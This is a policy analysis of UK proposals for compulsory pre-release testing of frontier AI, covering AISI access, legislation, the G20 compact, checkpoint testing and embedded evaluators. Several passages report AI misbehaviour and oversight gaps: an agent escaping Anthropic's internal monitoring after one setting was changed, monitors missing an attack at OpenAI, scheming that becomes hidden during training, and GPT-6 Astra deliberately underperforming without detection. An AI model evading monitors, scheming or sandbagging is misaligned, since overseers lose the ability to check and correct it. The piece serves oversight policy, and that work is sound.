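On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, called for an AI Act and a new regulator. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says that British law mostly applies once someone puts an AI system to use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent its release. The new regulator could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones from the market, according to *AI & Human Rights*, an analysis by the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026). ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the regulator could also impose sanctions and would set stricter duties for riskier systems.

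The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers much more than frontier models, including software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline and recognises faces in public. Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one regulator could understand every sector from healthcare to legal services. That is a good reason not to make one body test everything, but a weak argument against compulsory tests for a handful of frontier models.

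The government had until 14 November to reply to the human rights committee. No reply appears to be public.

Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Its eleven members, including Maynard, come from three parties. They want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The bill would require developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access", according to SCL. It would also require a safety assessment, with independent scrutiny, before such a system was deployed.

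The duties would begin before any outside test, while a developer was still building a system and using it internally. A new regulator could pause high-risk training and testing at that stage, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service if nobody could control its risks.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would not give these powers to AISI. It wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that it says AISI's work has depended on. The Tony Blair Institute made a similar argument in 2024, warning that AISI would lose its position as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. The LabourList article argued instead that AISI should become the regulator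 because it already has the experts.

The case for separating AISI from the regulator is good but easy to overstate. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI showed government testers known weaknesses in their safeguards, which no company would be keen to show a body that could fine it. But if AISI passed everything it learned to a regulator, the companies would run much the same risk. Separation would encourage openness only if the law limited what AISI could pass on, or protected developers from punishment for weaknesses they voluntarily disclosed and then fixed. The regulator would also need staff who understood AISI's evidence, and would have to compete with AISI to hire them.

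### What a duty would add

The main advantage of a legal duty is that AISI's access would no longer depend on developers' goodwill. Developers could not lawfully withhold a model sold in Britain or hand it over too late, and ministers could threaten a penalty. The duty would help most in the cases Maynard raised, in which AISI got models but could not finish its work.

Mythos 5.1 is a weaker example than it first appears, because Anthropic reportedly gave nobody outside the United States access to it. If a British law applied only to models offered to British customers, Anthropic could have obeyed it without giving AISI access.

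A duty would also treat developers more equally. Under the voluntary system, a company that cooperates has to support AISI's staff, risk a delay and accept that the results may embarrass it, while one that doesn't take part avoids all of this. A developer may be willing to wait four weeks if its rivals have to wait too, but not if they can use the time to take its customers. This may be one reason Anthropic told MPs in October that it wanted mandatory rules.

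A legal requirement would put only the developers it covered on an equal footing. The Tony Blair Institute suggested that a first bill should cover well-resourced developers of highly capable models and exempt smaller ones, which seems sensible because a small company might not have the staff to support a month of tests. Chinese developers of open-weight models would be harder to include, whatever their size.

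The third benefit would be consequences for bad results, such as a regulator delaying a launch. Someone would have to decide which results are bad enough, though, and that could be hard. GPT-6 Astra looked worse than its predecessor in AISI's simulation but better in OpenAI's own tests, so two competent regulators could reach different decisions about it.

The Commons committee lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm. A power to stop launches would be hard to use fairly without them. Parliament could start with a milder rule, requiring a developer to answer AISI's findings in writing before launch and to publish as much of the answer as security allows. This wouldn't need an agreed danger threshold, and it would make a bad result harder to ignore.

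### Can Britain regulate companies that are mostly American?

Narayan told MPs that none of the main developers was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, though Google DeepMind is based in London. The Commons committee also says that most developers of the best models are outside British jurisdiction.

Parliament could require access even from developers based abroad, by making it a condition of selling their products in Britain. The EU already attaches conditions to the sale of AI products, wherever the seller comes from.

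The objection is much stronger for activity abroad. A British regulator could not inspect an American data centre without permission or enforce an order to pause training there. It could threaten to keep the finished model out of Britain, and a company might comply to protect its sales. The success of the committee's proposals on training and internal deployment would therefore depend on how much the company valued the British market. The threat would be nearly useless for an open-weight model that a Chinese company had already published.

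Narayan cited the Chinese models to argue that stopping releases was not a practical way to protect the country, and that it should concentrate on becoming more resilient. This is a reasonable argument against relying on a power to block releases, but a poor one against compulsory access. Hospitals and banks can prepare better if AISI sees a new model early, and new capabilities usually appear first in the closed American models.

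### Would companies leave, or cooperate less?

If testing before a British release were compulsory, a developer might launch in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all. A short delay would be a nuisance for ordinary customers but a bigger problem for security, because criminals abroad could use the new model against British targets while AISI was still testing it and British defenders were waiting for it. The testing would be worth much less if the model were already on sale in other countries.

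How likely this is depends on how burdensome complying would be. Most large developers have kept working with the EU's rules, but the EU is a much larger market than the UK and does not make them wait for an official test before launching. Its experience therefore offers only limited reassurance about a British law that required them to wait.

Estimates of the economic cost can also mislead. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that put the cost to Britain of adding five years to the rollout of AI at more than £150 billion, but a four-week test would delay only one new model, and for far less time. The Commons committee argues that safeguards could speed up adoption, because businesses hesitate to use technology they don't trust. That is plausible, but it does not show that compulsory testing in particular would increase trust.

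Another worry is that companies would do only what the law required. Lawyers might start to control what engineers tell AISI. The institute's best access so far has come from voluntary projects, and a statute could hardly list every document or conversation that might be useful.

No direct evidence shows how far cooperation would shrink. The legal minimum could also be better than what AISI sometimes gets now. A 20-working-day rule would have given it far longer with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers would still have commercial reasons to let skilled outsiders look for weaknesses in their models, because flaws that AISI finds before launch can be fixed before customers find them. Cooperation seems most likely to shrink on informal advice and early warnings, and least likely to shrink on access to the model itself.

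### What if Washington forbids it?

A British law requiring access might have helped developers resist the White House's reported request in September 2026, because a company can more easily decline a request if complying would break another country's law. But a company might still have preferred a British fine to a dispute with its own government.

An American developer would have to obey a binding order from its own government, such as June's export restrictions on two Anthropic models, even if British law required it to give AISI access. Britain could then punish the developer for obeying or keep the model off the British market, but neither would get AISI a copy.

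A legal requirement also carries a political risk. Trump has called European fines on American technology companies "a form of taxation", Jackson reports, and might view a British penalty the same way. A sensible law would excuse a developer from giving access while a foreign order prevented it, but would still require the developer to tell the British government about the order.

### What a law would have to settle

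The proposals would all toughen oversight, but they differ on what it should cover. The table includes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in November, because its rules on timing are unusually clear.

| Proposal | Which models | When testing or assessment applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's plan, 2024–25 | The most powerful, from a handful of companies | Before deployment | No bill introduced |
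| Tony Blair Institute | Highly capable models from well-resourced developers | Details left to later rules | AISI advises; a new regulator may come later |
| Commons committee | Designated high-risk systems | During development, before deployment and after material changes | Ministers set limits and a regulator enforces them |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | AI systems generally, with stricter duties for riskier ones | Before release and throughout a system's life | A single new AI body |
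| American bill | Frontier models | Before first release and after substantial changes | The NSA recommends changes, which developers must generally make |

A law would have to define which models need testing. Under a threshold based on training computation, like the EU's, companies know in advance whether the law covers them, but a small model with one very dangerous ability can be missed. Ministers or a regulator could catch that model by designating it, but its developer might not learn that it needed a test until shortly before launch. A law could use a computing threshold for most cases and give ministers or a regulator the power to add others. Testing a model alone would miss much of the danger from an agent with tools, passwords and access to a network. eWeek points out that the law would also have to specify which of these a test covers.

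A law requiring access would have to specify which versions of a model it covers. Ludlam and colleagues object that AI never reaches the market in a final version, because developers keep updating it. The Commons committee proposes requiring a new assessment after a material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use. Someone would have to define "material", or companies would call every change minor. The law would also have to entitle AISI to both a version without safeguards and the final configuration. Maynard's complaint about GPT-5.5 concerned the final configuration, so a law that gave AISI only an early checkpoint would not fix it.

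A law could normally give AISI 20 working days to test a model, which is the period in the EU's code and about the same as the 30 calendar days in the American bill. That should be enough time for a light test followed by a standard one. The law could allow an extension for slower tests only if the early results were worrying. The count should start when AISI has working access to the right version of the model. Otherwise a company could use up the time by sending the wrong model or fixing a broken login slowly.

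The American bill lets a developer launch a model if the government misses its deadline, which gives companies a reason to submit models when testers are busy. If nobody could launch until the tests were finished, every staff shortage at AISI would slow the industry.

The answer could depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers could release it when the deadline passed and restrict it later if the remaining tests went badly. The case for making the publisher of an open-weight model wait is much stronger, because nobody can reverse the release. The Commons committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

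The Commons committee says that companies and the public should know who sets the limits, what evidence they use and what right there is to challenge their decisions. This matters because ministers want AI investment as well as safety, and could be tempted to overlook a bad test result or punish a company they disliked. Ministers would find it harder to pressure a regulator that applied published limits and explained its decisions. Appeals would have to be quick to be useful before a launch.

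The Tony Blair Institute would leave thresholds, model access and test methods out of the Act so that officials could update them. AISI's hardest cyber range was useful for only one round of tests, so any method fixed by Parliament would soon be obsolete. But an Act that left everything to later rules could have no effect for years. The institute's paper mentions the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was meant to become an independent body but never did. Parliament could avoid such a delay by putting the duty to give access, the rule for missed deadlines and the right of appeal in the Act, and leaving the number of days and the technical thresholds to regulations.

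### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham is focusing on an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Leaders would approve it at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK.

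10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the agreement. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The aim of independent checks comes closest to a right of access, but it does not specify whether the checks would happen before release or whether a government would carry them out.

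At home, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for services such as hospitals, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. As Downing Street describes it, the bill protects possible targets of an attack but does not require developers to submit their models.

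An international agreement, unlike a British law, could commit the American government to letting its companies share models. It would need Trump's consent, though, and China is also in the G20. There is some contact with China, since the chair of a Chinese expert committee on AI governance attended a meeting on AI that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*. But a text acceptable to both the American and Chinese governments may well be vague.

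The Commons committee wants ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency by mid-February 2027, including cooperation on model access and an assessment of whether to seek a treaty. It says the talks must not delay safeguards at home. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit before drafting a bill, AISI will depend on voluntary access throughout 2027.

The king's September meeting in Scotland led to a second one at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) reported that at the first meeting he asked the industry's leaders whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that each company should test its own products and hold back any that were unsafe.

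The discussions produced ten "Dumfries House Principles" in December, published by the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that had helped with the discussions. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to stay in control. One describes prudence at the frontier as common sense.

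Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the foundation said the principles were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised them for looking "beyond regulation". The king hoped they would help people "translate principle into practice", according to HeadTopics' *King Charles warns little time to lose*. No account of the meeting mentions any of the companies promising to give AISI a model before release.

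## Could testing start earlier without delaying release?

Much of the testing could start earlier. AISI can run its slowest tests on a checkpoint while the developer is still training the model, then use the last days before launch to check the final version. A developer can also give a model to a few customers while testing continues. But neither change does much about the months when only a company's own staff use a model. Some researchers want outside evaluators to work inside developers' offices during that period.

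### Is release the right deadline?

Testing before release made most sense when a model did nothing until a customer typed a question. Developers now use new models as agents that write code, run experiments and help build the next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research predicted that companies would use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else had access.

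AISI's leaders now share this concern. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026) is about models that help to build their successors. According to a long summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, they wrote that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and outside researchers could therefore learn very late what the best AI can do.

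The letter draws on figures that are largely the developers' own estimates. In August, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power and training data, and models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

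Even partial automation of AI development can cause problems. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next model. The directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A test in the last week before launch comes too late to prevent such harm, and a model the company never launches may not be tested at all.

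The alternative is to test a model before staff start using it for practical work, as OpenAI does itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without live internet access. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions about each move, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies are part of OpenAI.

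Outsiders could test a model while only the company's employees can use it. They would focus on whether the model stays within its limits, whether it sabotages its work and whether the company would notice. How well it refuses a criminal's questions matters less at this stage. METR has already tested some developers' best internal models, but outside testing still usually depends on a planned release.

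Earlier checks also take time. OpenAI says its new requirements slow the pace of releases. If a company keeps a model from its researchers for two weeks, it loses the benefit of using it instead of the old one. This may delay later models, though customers waiting for the current one might not notice any delay.

### Testing a model while it is still in training

Suppose again that a company wants to launch on 30 June and AISI needs three weeks. If the company provides a checkpoint on 1 June, AISI can finish its main tests by 21 June. If AISI then gets the final version on 22 June, it has eight days to repeat the most important tests without delaying the launch.

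This need not be expensive for the developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that a company can offer a checkpoint through an API, as it does with a released model, while training continues. (Jacob Charnock also led the January paper on levels of access.)

Tests of dangerous abilities are the best ones to start early. Tests of safeguards mostly have to wait, because an early checkpoint may not yet refuse requests as the released model will, and the classifiers may not be ready.

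The recheck needs enough attempts to detect a change. If a checkpoint succeeds at a task 30% of the time and the final model 60% of the time, testers need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Ten attempts with each would usually miss it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 42 attempts would cost about $7,000. The recheck is affordable if AISI has prepared it and the company supplies enough computing power.

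Early testing can also find things that a test of the final model would miss. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Testers who see only the final version can't tell when such a change happened or which part of training caused it.

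With standing access, AISI would automatically get a company's major checkpoints instead of negotiating over each model. This would save time on contracts and logins, and could cover models the company never meant to release. AISI would need more staff to keep up, though, and no government is publicly known to have such an arrangement. Google DeepMind has come closest in Britain by promising "priority technical access", but it did not mention models still in training.

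As an easier first step, outside evaluators could write the tests and let developers run them on their own checkpoints, which Charnock and colleagues suggest for early pilots. This would be awkward for AISI, which keeps its questions secret. AISI could share older tests and save the new ones for the final version of the model, but the older tests might be too easy by then.

### Tests that run themselves

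Developers already run automated tests throughout training. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built their own systems for finding weaknesses before and after release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a playbook describing the software it built over two years to test models. The institute says other organisations can adopt single parts or use the whole design to build "their own AISI".

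Early testing saves the most time when the same test works on every checkpoint. If a model's biology score rose suddenly, for example, AISI could assign experts to that area before launch.

But a cheap test misses the same kinds of problems even when it is repeated twenty times. Anthropic argued in a paper on 13 November that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first and then help after the user gradually changes the context. Repeated testing also gives developers more chances to adjust a model until it passes, even if they never see the questions, so testers need some new tasks at the end.

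### Sharing the work between governments

The UK and US governments could test models more thoroughly in the same period if they divided the work, for example with AISI covering hacking and its American counterpart covering biology. The Indian Express reported that AISI was working with the US government and developers in October to assess the latest models. There is no public account of how they divided the tests.

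The governments could split the slow tests and both run a few of the important ones. Dividing all the work would be a mistake, because two teams can get different results, as they did in the hacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Governments can share testing methods more easily than they can share access to models. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A country that uses AISI's methods needn't spend years developing its own, but it still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Cooperation also saves no time if one government makes the other wait until it has finished testing.

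### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, selected customers get the model before the public does. Developers already do this with some of their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Letting a limited group of companies use a model under close monitoring gives defenders a head start while AISI runs its slower tests. It also produces evidence that no laboratory can, because some bad behaviour appears only when a model meets situations unlike those in its training. If fifty companies use a model this way for a month, they will probably put it in situations that AISI's staff never thought of.

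The first customers bear some of the risk, as do outsiders whom an agent might harm. A small release also doesn't guarantee outside testing, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. The method works for open-weight models only until their weights are published.

Staging a release helps most if test results can still change the later stages. A developer could promise not to expand access until AISI has reported, or until a fixed date if AISI is late. If the company has already announced a public launch for the following week, the results are unlikely to affect it.

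### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues compare this to inspection in other industries. The American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at every power plant.

There have been two attempts so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting let an agent escape monitoring, because the system no longer recognised the agent's traffic as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The system also missed subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed that fault within 24 hours. METR said some weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious"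 to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good reason for evaluators to work inside the company.

The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, but the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, and they could not question the model involved. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to help with the examination, but these were often unreliable.

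The attack also showed that a company's summary figures can mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests where the attack took place. An outsider who saw only the percentage would have had no reason to ask about those tests.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle:

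| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, alignment of models | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Using internal systems, questioning staff, reading documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
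| When do assessments take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What are the terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
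| Who hears about serious problems? | No set procedure, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then an oversight body |

They recommend continuous assessment because companies keep changing their models, monitors and agent permissions. A report on one month's arrangements may be out of date by the next. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, evaluators could return at regular intervals and stay until they have answered their questions.

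Under the publication rules, evaluators would control the report, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that made it look bad. The company would also have to publish which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected any others. These rules would be a considerable improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could remove nearly any non-public information.

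Developers' usual worries about trade secrets are stronger here, because an evaluator might overhear one and later join a competitor. A court could also order the disclosure of an evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, supervised areas and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a rival. Developers would still face some risk of embarrassment, because the purpose of testing is to find problems.

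The proposal has other limits. To the authors' knowledge, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the controls that confine internal agents. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may become too friendly with them, but rotating evaluators means newcomers must learn the company's systems. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that accepts them takes legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

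Embedded assessment also doesn't replace AISI's tests. Charnock and colleagues' main proposal excludes pre-release tests of finished models, because evaluators can usually run those through an API. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so moving them into companies could leave fewer for those tests, at least until more organisations learn to do the work.

The British government might not learn much either. Under the paper's proposal, evaluators would at first escalate serious problems only as far as the company's board or another oversight body. The paper also favours a route to government, but expects it to be hard to establish while the assessments are voluntary. AISI could send its own staff as evaluators, but a company that hesitates to show a foreign government an unreleased model might be even more reluctant to let that government's employees work in its offices.

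### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks in the company's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Anthropic could remove secrets from the team's reports, but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything.

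By early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appeared to have published a report from such a team. This is weak evidence of delay, because even a team that started in September and reported every three months would not have published until December. A better early sign would be whether the companies have disclosed the team's terms, since they could already say who the evaluators are, what they may see and whether they may publish without permission.

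OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and has its strongest models try to break out of its training environment to test the barriers. It says it also requires safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An embedded team could check whether these measures work as described.

### AISI's best-practice programme

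AISI is also trying to influence how companies develop models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially as dangers now appear during development. AISI wants to work with developers and others on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to make requirements mandatory. The programme follows Burnham's 22 September commitment to work towards principles and standards for secure and suitably transparent development.

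In the November letter, AISI's directors promised draft voluntary standards within weeks. Inc. Russia reports that these will cover monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research and risk management. No draft appeared to be public by early December.

The nearest thing so far is AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It introduces the subject but sets no standard. AISI warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring models could become less effective as AI develops. That would affect pre-release tests too, since testers rely on the same transcripts and written reasoning. OpenAI has already found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, can deliberately do badly in tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this.

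The ten voluntary practices that American agencies issued on 16 October also cover these earlier stages. They include a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment begins, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The work should start only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. Checking then is more useful than checking on launch day, but the decision stays with the people who want to start. The practices also mention independent external auditors, who could at least examine the reasoning.

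Voluntary standards could save time if they specified what records a developer keeps during training. AISI would then begin its final tests knowing which abilities had grown quickly, which safeguards had failed and what the company had changed. The standards would be less useful if a company ignored them, which is one reason the Commons committee wants legal controls on training and internal deployment.

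### Should AISI depend less on early access?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Tech Policy Press, November 2026) that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They noted that AISI's access to new American models was restored after 17 days in the autumn. AISI had little control over the interruption, which may have been longer or shorter than 17 days because that figure is the time between the press reports of 24 September and 11 October.

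They want AISI to put more effort into work that does not depend on seeing a model first. For example, it could help build a British industry of AI testing companies. AISI's program Inspect could become the standard tool, and AISI could help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify the firms that met them. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit for this.

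Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to do more research on subjects that neither the American nor the Chinese government may be trusted to handle alone. Their examples include verifying claims about AI and tracing what agents have done. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

This is good advice about spreading risk, but it can be taken too far. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute's staff know what to test partly because they have worked with the newest models, and skilled people may be less keen to join if it gets models at the same time as everyone else. An assurance industry could still help with early testing, because embedded assessments need many more qualified evaluators than exist today and British firms could supply some of them.
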